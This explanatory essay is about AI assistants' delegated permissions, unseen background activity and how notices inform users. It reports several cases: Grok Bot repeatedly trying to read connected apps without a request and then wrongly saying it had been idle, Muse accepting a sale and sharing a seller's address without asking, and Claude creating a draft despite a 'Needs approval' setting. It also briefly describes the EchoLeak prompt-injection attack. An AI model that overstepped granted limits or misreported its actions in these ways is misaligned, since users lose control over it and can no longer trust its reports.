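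The permissions an administrator has granted can also expand. Anthropic has added scopes that let Claude send emails, change files and post in Teams once an organization enables those tools. Companies that consented before Anthropic added a certain Teams scope may see an error, which Anthropic tells administrators to fix by consenting again. This grants every permission on the current list, including write permissions, so an administrator who had deliberately revoked some of those must revoke them again.

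In organizations that added the connector before 9 November 2026, some of the new tools are off by default. On or after 9 December, Anthropic plans to turn them on and have Claude ask the user before each use, unless an administrator has chosen another setting. If the company has already approved the write permissions, the assistant will therefore be able to do more without any action by an administrator.

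The connector also weakens checks on the user's device. Some companies allow access to work data only from computers that meet their security rules. After Nora connects, requests come from Anthropic's servers. Anthropic found in its tests that Microsoft checks the device she used when she connected. If she connected on her office laptop and now uses Claude on an old tablet at home, the check still applies to the laptop.

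### When an administrator connects Claude

The connector can read only data that its scopes cover and that the signed-in person is allowed to open. Two people who connect Claude with the same scopes can therefore give it very different access. Anthropic states in its security guide that users cannot reach other people's private files or emails. ad-cloud-sec objects that some administrators can.

For Nora, the scope Sites.Read.All covers the SharePoint sites she can open. For a SharePoint administrator, ad-cloud-sec argues, the same scope can cover nearly every site in the company and employees' personal folders, because SharePoint takes the administrator's role into account. But an administrator's role includes managing mailboxes, not reading them, so Claude cannot read a colleague's mail unless someone has separately given the administrator access to it.

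ad-cloud-sec reported this to Anthropic on 8 April 2026. Anthropic replied, in ad-cloud-sec's paraphrase, that such accounts already have this access under Microsoft's rules and that the connector only reflects it. This is Microsoft's defence of Copilot again, and it is right about the permissions. But an administrator who wanted to read a colleague's file used to need special tools, and opening them was a deliberate act. With the connector, the file could turn up in the answer to an ordinary question.

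The post does not include search results that demonstrate this, so it is unclear whether Claude finds a colleague's files immediately or only after the administrator takes a further step to open the site. If a further step is necessary, much of the old protection remains. In either case, a simple remedy is for the company to restrict the connector to ordinary accounts, as ad-cloud-sec recommends, and for administrators to use a separate everyday account for Claude. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly suggested two principals for one person.

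### Microsoft's tests of rival connectors

In May 2026 Microsoft compared Copilot with the business versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Its testers asked each assistant to summarize a SharePoint file and changed the file's protections between tests. Microsoft sells Copilot and recommends it over the other three in its paper on the comparison. The paper also omits how often the testers repeated each request, so the individual results warrant caution.

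None of the four assistants could read a file that the user had no permission to open. When the user had permission but a data loss prevention policy applied, Copilot refused to process the labelled file, and the other three summarized it. Microsoft counts this against its rivals, but it had set up the policy specifically to block Copilot, so other companies' products could not be expected to follow it.

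The result still matters to customers, who may assume the label protects a file from every assistant. Anthropic's guide could encourage that assumption by stating that delegated permissions "inherently respect" data loss prevention policies. Both companies may be right if Anthropic means policies that stop the user from opening a file, since these would stop the connector too.

A more serious result involved a site that Microsoft had restricted to certain groups. The user was not in any of them, but Claude confirmed that the file existed and gave a general summary from search metadata, the descriptive information that accompanies a search result. If this is correct, Claude revealed something the user was not supposed to see. But the metadata presumably came from Microsoft's search service, so Microsoft may share the responsibility.

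Some of the paper's findings are hard to reconcile. In one test, Claude could not decrypt a file that the user was allowed to read. In another, Microsoft added a policy against Copilot, and Claude showed a decrypted preview. A policy against Copilot should not make it easier for Claude to decrypt a file, and the paper does not explain why the results differ.

The paper is more convincing when it distinguishes between live and synced connectors. A live connector fetches a file from Microsoft when the user needs it, so Microsoft checks the current permissions. A synced connector, which ChatGPT and Gemini can use, copies files to the assistant provider's servers in advance and relies on the permissions at the time of the last copy. If Nora loses access to a file in SharePoint on Monday morning and the next copy takes place on Tuesday, the assistant can still use that file to answer her questions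 for the rest of Monday.

### Agents that use someone else's access

In the cases so far, the assistant has used the permissions of the person asking the question, but it doesn't have to. Kolhe (2026), in *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience*, notes that some agents sign in under their own identity, and that users build others and share them with colleagues.

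Suppose Daniel, who works in human resources, builds an agent that answers questions about leave. He connects it through his own account and shares it with the whole company. Nora asks why a colleague is away until June. The agent searches with Daniel's permissions, finds a medical certificate and tells her what it says. The filter worked correctly, but it checked what Daniel may read, not what Nora may read, and she could not have opened the certificate herself. The agent is a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's story.

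An agent may use a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. If the company lets that account read the whole human resources site, everyone who can question the agent may learn what is there. It can also be hard to find out later who asked, because the records may show only the service account. Anthropic avoids these problems in its Microsoft 365 connector by requiring each user to sign in.

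But a service account can also be the safer choice. If the leave agent's account can read only the published leave rules, the agent cannot reveal a medical certificate to anyone, regardless of which files Nora or Daniel has permission to open. The account is safe as long as everyone who can ask the agent is allowed to see everything the account can read.

### Answers in a shared channel

The same condition applies when several people read one answer. When someone asks the agent a question in a Teams or Slack channel, everyone in the channel sees the reply, but the agent may have checked only the permissions of the person who asked.

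Suppose Nora, Daniel and a trainee called Wei share a channel, and the agent has five files to draw on.

| File | Nora | Daniel | Wei | Safe to use in the channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Project budget | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Client contract | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Salary list | No | Yes | No | No |

If Daniel asks a question, the agent can use four of these files with his permissions, including the salary list. Only the handbook and the project plan are safe, because all three people may open them. In mathematical terms, the safe set is the intersection of the readers' permissions. If *P* stands for the set of files that a person may open, then

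*safe set = P(Nora) ∩ P(Daniel) ∩ P(Wei)*.

If Wei were not in the channel, the budget would be safe too. Adding a reader can only shrink the set of safe documents or leave it unchanged. In a channel with 200 members, that set may include little beyond the documents that the whole company can read.

Kolhe describes a scenario from the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for signing in to online services. A finance chief sets up an agent in a Slack channel with her own credentials. When a junior analyst asks about the budget for pay, the agent draws on files that only the finance chief should see and reveals the chief executive's salary to the whole channel. Kolhe proposes that software should work out which permissions everyone in the channel shares before the agent retrieves anything, so that the salary never reaches the model. He works for Okta, which sells software for managing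 access, but his reasoning does not depend on Okta's products.

But he applies the idea too widely when he includes EchoLeak as an example. Researchers disclosed this prompt injection attack in 2025. An email could make Copilot send a user's data to an outsider's web address, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. Comparing channel members' permissions would not have stopped the attack, because the outsider was not a member of any channel.

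Microsoft's Channel Agent, which works in Teams channels, checks the permissions of the person who asks but not those of the other members, as Microsoft acknowledges. It may therefore summarize a file that some of them cannot open. The person asking gets a warning and is left to decide, but probably does not know what each colleague may read. Administrators can turn the agent off, but they cannot use a data loss prevention policy to stop it from summarizing labelled files.

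An agent could avoid the problem by sending the answer privately to the person who asked, but the rest of the channel wouldn't see it. Calculating the intersection of members' permissions lets the agent answer in the channel, but is reliable only for people who are members at the time. If newcomers can see the channel's history, someone who joins a month later can read an answer based on files they don't have permission to open.

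## How assistants work without being seen

Many assistants now start work without a request, unlike an agent in a shared channel, which waits until somebody asks it a question. They use the same permissions whether or not someone asks, but without a request, the person who granted those permissions isn't expecting any activity and has no reason to look for it.

### What can start an assistant

The simplest trigger is a schedule. In SpaceXAI's Grok Bot, a user can tell a Bot to clean up the inbox at six every weekday evening. This creates a routine, and a timer then starts the Bot each time. The user chose this, but perhaps only once, many months ago. Grok Bot runs on Cursor's agent platform, and according to Cursor's documentation, *Work with Grok Bot*, hiding a Bot from the sidebar does not pause its routines. Someone who hides an old Bot may therefore believe they have stopped it. As a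 safeguard, if the user has been away for a long time, Grok Bot may ask whether the routines should continue, and pause them if it gets no answer.

An event can also start a routine. SpaceXAI's examples include a new message in a Slack channel, a failed software test and a colleague's reaction with a particular emoji. Other people can therefore trigger a rule the user wrote. If Nora tells a Bot to respond to every new message in a channel, anyone who can post there can start the Bot at any hour, and the model receives the text of the post. This helps an attacker attempt prompt injection, because the attacker chooses both the wording and the timing. Cursor recommends narrow rules, though mainly because broad ones create noise and use up the customer's allowance.

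A Bot that needs help can start another Bot by messaging it. The second Bot does the work and may reply later. According to xAI's *Message and collaborate*, users can see the handoff in the conversation, but no setting prevents it. Users who don't want their Bots to message each other have to tell each one and ask it to remember.

Finally, the maker of an assistant can build in a regular check that the user never asked for. Moltbot Tutorial's *Proactive Messages*, a guide to an agent called Moltbot, describes a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent every few minutes to look for anything worth telling the user. In such a design, most checks will produce no message. If the agent reads Nora's calendar and finds no clashing meetings, she hears nothing, although it has read just as much as when it finds a clash and tells her.

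### Why closing the laptop makes no difference

When Nora shuts her laptop, it normally goes to sleep and the programs on it stop, including any coding assistant she started from Terminal. Grok Bot keeps working because hardly any of it runs on the laptop.

xAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises* describes the desktop and phone apps as thin clients, which means that they show the chat and pass on the user's approvals while the work happens elsewhere. Each user has a virtual machine in Cursor's cloud, where the Bots browse the web and run programs. Cursor keeps the access tokens for connected apps on separate servers.

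A check of Nora's calendar at night would follow the same steps as her own question about it, except that a timer on a server starts the turn (one run of the model with its instructions). Cursor's servers then add her token to the request and receive the events from Google. None of these steps involves her laptop, so the check would run even if the lid were closed, the battery were flat or Nora had quit the app.

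This arrangement has a security benefit because the Bot can use a connected app without receiving the token. An attacker cannot trick the model into revealing the token, but could still trick it into using the token. SpaceXAI also advertises the convenience of jobs that continue when the user steps away. The jobs keep running even after the user switches off their machine, though many people assume that doing so stops the program.

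### NewCore's study of Grok Bot

In the autumn of 2026 the security company NewCore found out by accident what such checks try to read. Its press release of 17 November, *xAI's Grok Bot Reached for Corporate Data Unprompted, Then Said It Hadn't* (2026), summarizes its report *Do You Know What Your Grok Bot Did Last Night?* NewCore had given its employees Grok Bot accounts and connected the accounts to the company's tools through a gateway, a checkpoint between an assistant and the services it uses that can hold, refuse and record requests. When a request needed approval, the gateway held it and notified the employee's phone. If the employee did not approve it within three minutes, the request expired.

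One employee asked a new Bot to look at the calendar. Later that day the phone showed another request to read the calendar, which the employee had not asked for. BuzzArena's *Ils demandent à Grok de ne plus agir sans autorisation*, a French retelling of an Ars Technica article, gives the times as 18:50 and 19:40 and reports three more requests the next day.

To see whether this was a fluke, Ido Hoorvitch and his team at NewCore set up a second Bot on another employee's account. That employee used it for real work once, approving each read separately, and declined every offer to continue automatically. BuzzArena's account of the events gives a partial timeline.

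| Time | What happened with the second Bot |
|---|---|
| Setup day | The Bot offers a daily summary before 8 a.m. The owner refuses, closes the app and shuts the laptop. |
| 18:46 and 19:54 that evening | The Bot tries to read the calendar in Notion, a note-taking service. |
| Fourth day | The owner gives the Bot tasks in GitHub, Jira, Slack and Gmail, and refuses four offers of automatic follow-up. The last message is at 16:14. |
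| 7:46 to 8:03 the next morning | The Bot tries Google Calendar, Gmail, GitHub and Notion. |
| From 11:13 | It tries Google Calendar, Gmail, Slack, Notion and GitHub. |
| 17:38 | The owner asks what it has been doing. The Bot answers that it was idle. |

Each Bot made its first unrequested attempt about four hours after setup. Over five days, they made 31 attempts, 12 of them on the last morning. The gateway held them all, nobody approved any, and no data reached the Bots. The phrase "unauthorized and unprompted access" in NewCore's subtitle is therefore too strong. NewCore also writes that the second Bot tried every application it had ever been connected to. This may be a slight exaggeration, because BuzzArena mentions work in Jira but no later attempt to read it.

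#### The four refusals

After the owner's refusals, the Bot replied, "I won’t set that up, and I’ll stop offering recurring check-ins", according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*. The owner had turned down routines, which a Bot sets up in the chat. The next morning's requests came from a different feature, which a server starts. Although the requests look like a broken promise, nothing in the published accounts suggests that the Bot set up a routine after promising not to.

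UA.News' *Grok Bot AI agent sent 31 data access requests without user commands* reports instead that the employee already knew about the background checks and told the Bot four times not to act independently. NewCore's account describes refusals of offers, and NewCore is the better authority on its own employees.

In either version, an instruction to the model could not have stopped the checks from starting, because the model did not decide to start them. The refusals might have affected what the model did next if the software had included them in the background turn, but it is unclear whether it did. Cursor warns users to back up safety limits with approvals and review rules, and not to rely on a Bot's memory alone.

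#### The vendor's answer

NewCore sent its logs to xAI's support team on 4 November. According to BuzzArena, the team replied the next day that the logged activity came from "proactive check-ins", a built-in feature that looks for tasks a Bot could do for its owner. Neither users nor administrators could turn the feature off. On 12 November xAI added a switch for administrators called "Proactive messages". It is on by default, so the checks continue unless an administrator turns them off. BuzzArena's statement that xAI has corrected the defect is therefore misleading. NewCore says it found no software vulnerability.

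The new switch may not help people who use Grok Bot on their own rather than through an employer. xAI's *Settings and notifications*, updated the day after the switch appeared, describes individual users' settings in some detail but lists no control for the checks.

NewCore calls the requests unauthorized. They broke its rules, which required an employee to approve each one, but it is less clear whether such requests are unauthorized in general. xAI promises that a Bot has no access by default and can use only the accounts that a user or team grants it. The owners had connected these accounts, and the 7:46 request relied on that earlier grant. The request combined inherited permission with silent operation, as did the search of Nora's old mailbox at 3 a.m.

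xAI could argue that people who connect Gmail to an agent with a reputation for initiative should expect it to read their mail. For that argument to work, they would have to know about the checks. The documentation mentions that a user's main Bot checks in on its own, and the list of software changes mentions brief background wakes, but NewCore found no statement that these involve reading connected apps. Elbadil's *روبوت «غروك بوت» ينفذ أفعالاً مرفوضة ويتجاهل الأوامر بالتوقف وينكرها* adds that a notice about automatic turns did appear during setup, but disappeared in under a minute without asking for consent.

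#### How far to trust the findings

NewCore sells the gateway that caught the requests, and it recommends putting such a gateway in front of one's agents as the first step after taking stock of them. UA.News reports that xAI did not answer questions from Ars Technica, so xAI's explanation has reached the public only through NewCore. Still, any administrator of a Grok Bot team can easily check the main claim by looking for the switch, and a company is unlikely to add a switch for checks it doesn't run.

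The number 31 is a poor guide to how much Grok Bot normally reads. When a request expires, an agent may try again or turn to another app, which would raise the count. But if the agent succeeded in reading the calendar, it might go on to open emails and documents related to each meeting, which would mean more reads than NewCore saw. Two accounts at one company are too few to settle this. NewCore says it found the checks on "multiple further accounts" but doesn't say how many.

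NewCore also says that only its gateway recorded the attempts. The employees saw no sign of them in their chats. xAI offers Action Recording, which stores every tool call and its outcome, but only to customers on its Enterprise plan. NewCore describes its employees' accounts as enterprise accounts, so it may have had access. It is unclear whether anyone had turned the feature on, or whether it covers proactive checks.

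### Background work that only reads

All 31 attempts were to read data, according to Playtech.ro's *Grok, inteligența artificială a lui Elon Musk, a încercat să acceseze e-mailuri*, which cites the security publication Dark Reading. The connected apps would also have let the Bots send emails, change calendar events and post in Slack. Elbadil reports that Grok Bot always asked before changing data.

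The checks are read-only, as is the background research of OpenAI's dots, according to The Indian Express. This restriction is useful because it should stop an agent from deleting a folder or messaging a client while its user is asleep. But it would have changed nothing in NewCore's study, where the agents only tried to read.

How a company enforces such a restriction also matters. The software can withhold every tool that changes data during a background turn, so the model cannot send an email. Or the company can give the model all the tools and instruct it to use only the ones that read data. In a quiet week, both versions might produce the same 31 reads. But if an email contains a stranger's instruction to forward a bank statement, the first version prevents the model from forwarding it, while the second relies on the model following the company's instruction instead of the stranger's.

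NewCore points out that the companies behind an agent keep what it reads in their transcripts and logs. So even when a check finds nothing worth mentioning, it can leave a copy of Nora's clinic letter on a server she has never heard of.

An agent with access to several apps can also post private information from one in another. Cybernews reports that in October a technology executive found that Grok Bot had posted his personal banking information in a company Slack channel, after he connected the Bot to his bank account. The report does not say what started the Bot, so proactive checks may not have been involved. Grok Bot makes every connected app available to all of a user's own Bots, so a separate Bot for household finances would still have had access to Slack.

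Access to a mailbox can also give an assistant access to other accounts. Many websites email a one-time code to check that the person signing in controls the mailbox. Cursor's documentation says a Bot can read such a code from a connected Gmail or Outlook account. If Nora has asked the Bot to book a train, this saves her a minute. But some websites ask only for the code, so an assistant that can read her mail can sign in as Nora without her help. She may have thought the permission was for summarizing her inbox. After the sign-in, the website session stays open on Grok Bot's cloud computer for later tasks, and all her Bots share it.

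### The case for background work

An assistant that works only when somebody is watching saves that person little time. SpaceXAI's designers tried showing the Bot's computer screen beside the chat, but this encouraged people to watch it work. They also tried a short description of the current step, but people who saw one step wanted to see the rest, mainly to reassure themselves that the Bot was on the right track. The final design shows a moving avatar that users can hover over to read what the Bot is doing.

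There is a good argument for this. A check at 7:46 might find that a client has moved a meeting from ten o'clock to nine, which Nora would want to know before she leaves the house but would probably never have thought to ask. If the assistant had to wake her for permission, it would lose much of its value, and if she slept through the request, she would miss the meeting. NewCore's gateway had the same drawback. It kept the Bots away from the data, but every request expired, so the owners got nothing from the checks.

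However, this is an argument against interrupting people, and an assistant can leave a record without interrupting anyone. Grok Bot already does this for routines. SpaceXAI says the chat transcript shows which ones ran, and users can turn off a Bot's notifications separately. Nora could sleep through a routine at 3 a.m. and read about it at breakfast. The purpose of proactive checks doesn't require xAI to treat them differently from routines.

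The entries could become a nuisance. An agent that checks every half hour would add 48 lines a day to the chat, most of them for checks that found nothing. People would soon stop reading them, but a record can be useful even if nobody reads it daily. The software could fold the entries into a single line or put them on a separate page, where Nora could check them if the assistant ever mentioned something it should not know.

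The argument for background work is also weaker when the user has said no. The second employee at NewCore turned down help four times in one afternoon. Some people change their minds once they see a useful result, and a vendor may reasonably want to show them one. To do that, it could ask again after a month, without reading their mail in the meantime.

### Why an assistant's own account is not evidence

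At 17:38 on the last day, the second employee asked the Bot about its activity. The Bot looked through its history and replied that it had not touched Gmail, Slack, GitHub, Notion or Google Calendar, that no request had been blocked, and that it had been idle overnight and into the morning. The gateway's log recorded 12 requests that morning.

ynet's *שלושה מחקרים ישראליים, שורה של מחדלים* attributes the denial to the missing history, and the way these programs work makes this plausible. A language model does not by itself remember what it did in an earlier turn. For that it depends on its context, the messages and notes that the software supplies each time it runs. The proactive checks ran in turns that the software did not add to the chat history. When the owner asked about the night, the model received a conversation that stopped at 16:14 the day before and resumed with the question.

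The model treated the lack of requests in the history as proof that nothing had happened. To be accurate, it should have said that the history contained no requests but might be incomplete. Models learn to continue text in likely and helpful ways, and "I was idle" fits a conversation with no requests overnight. The answer was false but not necessarily a lie, since the model may have had no information that contradicted it. The answer sounded more reliable because the model had looked through the history first, but doing so did not make it more accurate.

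Such a denial is weak evidence when the assistant's history may be incomplete. Suppose an assistant runs a background check on 50 of 100 nights and always reports its history faithfully. If none of the checks are in the history, it denies any activity on all 100 nights and is wrong on 50, so the owner learns nothing by asking. If half of the checks are in the history, it admits to 25 and denies activity on the other 75 nights, and one in three of those denials is wrong. Every denial would be correct only if the history were complete, and the owner can't tell from the answer how complete it is.

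Muse told Jason Aten that it had information about his conversation because of incoming notifications. Meta later said this explanation was incorrect. Perhaps the model's context contained the text of the messages but nothing about how they had arrived, and the model supplied a plausible route. Meta has not confirmed this. An explanation like this can mislead a user more than a denial, because it gives them something specific to fix. Someone who believed Muse might have turned off notifications and left the message sync running.

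Assistants sometimes describe their actions correctly. The coding assistant in NordLayer's case acknowledged in a message that it had leaked passwords, and by NordLayer's account it had. It had just read the passwords, so they were probably still in its context. An admission like this is a good reason to change the passwords at once, but it is less useful for working out how many leaked, because the assistant may not have had its earlier sessions in its context. Even an assistant with complete context may not answer honestly, as OpenAI's shelved model suggests.

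The vendors' advice only partly reflects this. Cursor recommends asking a Bot for links to its sources, screenshots, timestamps and a short log of its actions, and xAI's documentation gives similar advice. The links are useful because Nora can compare the originals with what the Bot told her. A log the model writes on request is another self-report, even if every line has a timestamp. It can help her check work she knows about, but it may omit a search she never requested, and she would have no link to that search's sources.

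## Why people miss permission requests, and which notices help

Because an assistant's answers about its own activity are unreliable, Nora depends on what the software shows her without her asking, such as a consent screen, a prompt, a menu bar icon or a list of what the assistant did. Each of these works only if she notices and understands it, and she must also remember a consent screen months later. Studies of phones and online accounts suggest that many people miss, misunderstand or forget such notices.

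### Evidence from phones and Google accounts

In 2012, Android phones showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. To find out whether people noticed and understood the list, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed 25 in a laboratory. In both studies, 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3 percent of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allow.

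The laboratory figure represents about four people, so it would be weak evidence on its own. But it supports the survey, which relied on people's descriptions of their own behaviour, because researchers found the same result when they watched other people install apps.

People who skip the list may still object to what an app does afterwards. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues had 36 people carry phones with a modified version of Android that recorded each time an app used a permission. The phones recorded about 27 million uses in about a week. Three quarters of these happened while the app was not visible, mostly with the screen off. The researchers then interviewed the participants about examples from their own phones. At least 80 percent would have blocked at least one request, and overall they wanted to block more than a third of the requests.

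These numbers also show why a phone cannot ask for permission each time. The 27 million uses among 36 people come to 750,000 per person, or more than one per second, day and night. Many were for minor things such as checking the network connection, but asking about even a small fraction would produce too many requests to answer.

In *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, Balash, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked 432 Google users whether they had ever given an outside app access to their account, and 52 percent remembered at least one such app. The researchers then invited participants back to look at the apps listed on their accounts. Of the 214 who took part, 67 percent had at least one.

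The two groups were not identical, so the gap of 15 percentage points is a rough measure of forgetting. It probably understates the problem, because someone who remembered one app out of ten still counted as remembering. After looking at their lists, participants worried most about apps that could see personal details such as their email address. They worried less about access to calendars, emails and stored files, which is the access an assistant usually needs.

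Permission requests are harder to judge when they come from an AI assistant. In 2012, someone who saw that a flashlight app requested their location could tell this was odd. An assistant has a plausible use for almost any permission, so its requests rarely look odd. It is also harder to rely on the careful minority who read the permission list and warn others in reviews, because what an assistant does with a mailbox depends on the mail in it and on what the user asks for.

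The phone results may not fully apply to AI agents. Android has since replaced the list with prompts that appear when an app needs a permission, and people who try a new agent may be more careful than the average phone owner in 2012. But Jason Aten, who disputes that he gave Muse his messages, is a technology columnist, and the man at the centre of another dispute about Muse is a consumer technology reviewer.

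### The keyboard on Facebook Marketplace

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Muse handle the sale of his computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse agreed to a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup, all without his knowledge.

The buyer reached the building around 9:15 p.m., according to Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace*. At 9:27 an automated message from Robb's account told him, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was not available, and the buyer eventually left. SMARTmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu* adds that Muse then apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and only afterwards told Robb what had happened.

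Robb at first objected that he had approved neither the sale nor the sharing of his address. According to SMARTmania, he then went through the records with Meta's team and added that, while setting up Muse, he had allowed it to send messages to interested buyers. He could grant this permission once or permanently, and he chose "Allow Always". The messages followed a template that included the pickup address, which he had entered himself. He had still expected Muse to ask him before it accepted a particular offer.

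Robb later accepted that he had given permission to send messages, but he doesn't appear to have accepted that he approved the sale. This account comes from one outlet's retelling, though his admission is more credible because it weakens his own complaint. Meta said its review found no breach of the privacy settings. Robb says the company also promised to explain more clearly what such a permission covers.

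Mint attributes the problem to the difference between permitting a task and approving each action within it. Meta had said that Muse would ask before sensitive actions such as sending messages or making purchases. Meta also runs a second program, Sentinel, on the same virtual machine as Muse. According to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*, nothing Muse does reaches the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel decides when to ask the user. After Robb chose "Allow Always", Sentinel presumably had no reason to ask about another message.

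The same permission covers messages with very different consequences, because they all go through the same tool. The assistant can write "Yes, it is still available," which commits Robb to nothing, or "come to this address tonight," which brings a stranger to his door. Robb seems to have thought of the permission as covering the first kind of message, and he gave it before there was any offer to consider.

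Meta can make a good case for letting Muse accept an offer if the user has set a lowest price, because it advertises Muse as able to negotiate and an agent that cannot agree to anything is a poor negotiator. The same argument is weaker for a button whose wording covers sending messages but which also lets Muse close a sale.

The buyer had even less information, because he couldn't reliably tell which messages came from Robb and which from Muse. Robb has suggested labelling automatic replies "Sent By Muse". This would not burden the seller, and the buyer might then have asked for a human reply before setting out.

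### Approval fatigue

A seller whose assistant negotiates for them might choose "Allow Always" because approving every message could take as much work as writing it. If an assistant asks too often, people start to approve its requests without reading them, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. Anthropic found that users of its coding assistant, Claude Code, approved 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Techlicious, a consumer technology site.

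On its own, the percentage of permission requests that people approve is a poor measure of attention, though it often looks alarming at first. Most of what a coding assistant asks to do is harmless, so a careful person would also approve most requests. The important measure is how many bad requests people approve, which can differ greatly between two developers with the same overall approval rate.

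Suppose two users each see 1,000 permission prompts, 80 of which they would refuse after careful thought. Each approves 93 percent and refuses 70. The first user reads the prompts, and all 70 of her refusals are among the 80 bad requests, so 10 bad requests get through. The second clicks without reading, so his 70 refusals fall at random. He stops about six of the bad requests and lets about 74 through.

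A company could distinguish the two by occasionally showing a harmless test request that any attentive user would refuse. Without such a test, the better evidence for fatigue comes from older research on privacy prompts. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites several studies in which people who felt overwhelmed by prompts granted more permissions than they should have.

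#### Letting a model decide

One response is to have a second language model review permission requests and pass only some of them to the user. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found this kind of review in several. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, offers it as a setting that is off by default. Users can turn it on only for all tools in a session, not for individual ones.

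In the Claude chatbot, a user can set a tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". The technical record marked the request as requiring no approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt, though this self-report may not give the real reason. An unsent draft does little harm, but somebody who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to be asked. Only blocking the tool was sure to prevent such decisions.

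In its ordinary chat mode, by contrast, ChatGPT asked before every action that its permissions covered, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. In agent mode, where the model controls a browser on a remote computer, they could not set permissions at all, and ChatGPT opened Gmail without asking. A person used to frequent prompts in chat mode might take their absence in agent mode as a sign that nothing was happening.

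These are observations of closed products that change quickly, so some settings may already work differently. They still show that the same company can offer both constant prompts and no prompts.

#### Predicting what the user would choose

Assistants can also learn from a person's earlier decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a user study on what people would let an agent share. Participants' choices depended on the situation, but each person was fairly consistent in similar situations. A model trained on these choices predicted them correctly about 85 percent of the time, and about 94 percent when it was confident.

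Software could use such a model to ask only about doubtful cases. This would considerably reduce the number of prompts, but at 94 percent accuracy, six in every hundred automatic decisions would still be wrong. Users are likely to notice a wrong refusal because the task fails, but after a wrong approval they see only a finished task. The software would need to show people its automatic decisions afterwards so that they could correct mistakes.

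### Four kinds of notice

A prompt is only one way to inform someone. The table compares it with three others.

| Notice | What Nora learns | What it costs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent at setup | Which kinds of data the assistant may use | A few seconds, once | She forgets it or cannot foresee how the assistant will use it |
| Approval for each action | What the assistant is about to do | An interruption each time, and a delay if she is away | She approves without reading, or the request expires |
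| Live indicator | That an app is using its access now | Space on the screen and some distraction | She is not looking, or the icon is always there |
| Summary afterwards | What the assistant read and did | A few minutes of reading, and storage for the record | The harm is already done, or she never opens it |

The first three notices would not alert Nora to the 3 a.m. search of her old mailbox, because she gave her consent two years ago and is asleep when the prompt or icon would appear. An approval request that expires, as Grok Bot's did at NewCore's gateway, would stop the search, but it would also stop every useful search at that hour. A message at breakfast saying "searched your old mailbox, opened one letter from a clinic" would tell her what she needs to know, provided it comes from the software's records and not from the model.

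In the keyboard sale, Muse's summary reached Robb too late, after the buyer had visited and left. A prompt before Muse accepted the offer would have been worth the interruption, because a shared address cannot be taken back and the decision comes up only once per sale. A live indicator on his phone might have helped if he had happened to look.

The number of actions matters as much as their seriousness. Suppose Nora's assistant reads 200 items and sends five messages on an ordinary day, and each approval takes her five seconds. Approving everything would take about 17 minutes, and she would almost certainly stop reading the prompts. Approving only the messages would take 25 seconds. This is a strong argument for having the assistant ask before it sends something to another person and summarize what it merely reads.

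Reading can still do harm, since the provider may keep what the assistant reads, so a rule that requires the assistant to ask only before sending would be too lax. The assistant need not ask before checking today's calendar for the hundredth time, but it should ask before its first search of a mailbox that nobody has used for a year, because that first search happens only once and Nora has probably forgotten the permission.

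The assistant still needs consent at setup before it can begin, but the research on Google accounts casts doubt on whether that consent keeps people informed for long. A yearly reminder that lists the connected accounts and when the assistant last used each one would take little effort. The date of last use would be especially helpful, since Nora could disconnect an account she had forgotten or investigate one the assistant had used without her knowledge.

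### Apple's changes to macOS

Apple has begun to revise several of these notices on the Mac. On 2 October 2026, the company warned about the risks of Full Disk Access and promised that granting it would require "very explicit user action", according to IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access*. Help Net Security's *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* notes that the announcement gave another reason: a communication app with this access can also compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to. Those people never see a consent screen on the user's Mac.

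The first test version of macOS 27.3 followed on 3 November. A code researcher known as pdfu found a disabled feature in it that would change how apps get onto the Full Disk Access list. Currently, if an app tries to read a protected file without permission, macOS blocks it, records the attempt and can add the app to the list with access turned off. With the new feature, the user would have to add the app by hand.

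The same version contained an unfinished feature called Private Folders, which might let users grant access to one protected folder at a time. IBTimes UK considers this potentially the more important change, because Full Disk Access remains just as broad even when it is harder to grant. It was unclear whether Private Folders would cover the folder that holds the Messages database.

#### What the second beta changes

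Apple announced more changes later in November, with the second beta. The main one splits a setting called Device Control and Data Access in two. IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* explains that in macOS 27.2, this single setting lets an app read and send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control other apps. After the split, Accessibility is for assistive technology, such as software that helps disabled people use a computer, and System & App Protection Override is for apps that control other apps or run automated tasks.

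The second setting lets users choose which apps an assistant can access. Nora could let it work in Mail but not in Messages. Previously, a Mac user who wanted help with email through this setting had to give the assistant access to the other apps too.

Users can also require an app to ask each time it needs access. This is the per-action approval listed in the table and has the same drawback, but it is optional, so people can reserve it for apps they use rarely. Nora could use it for an assistant that opens her photos twice a year, but requests from one that sorts her mail every hour would soon wear her out.

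A new menu bar indicator also appears while an app uses the override setting to control another app. Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* reports that the indicator has attracted the most attention from early testers. It covers only what happens on the Mac, so it does not appear when an assistant on a company's servers reads Nora's mail.

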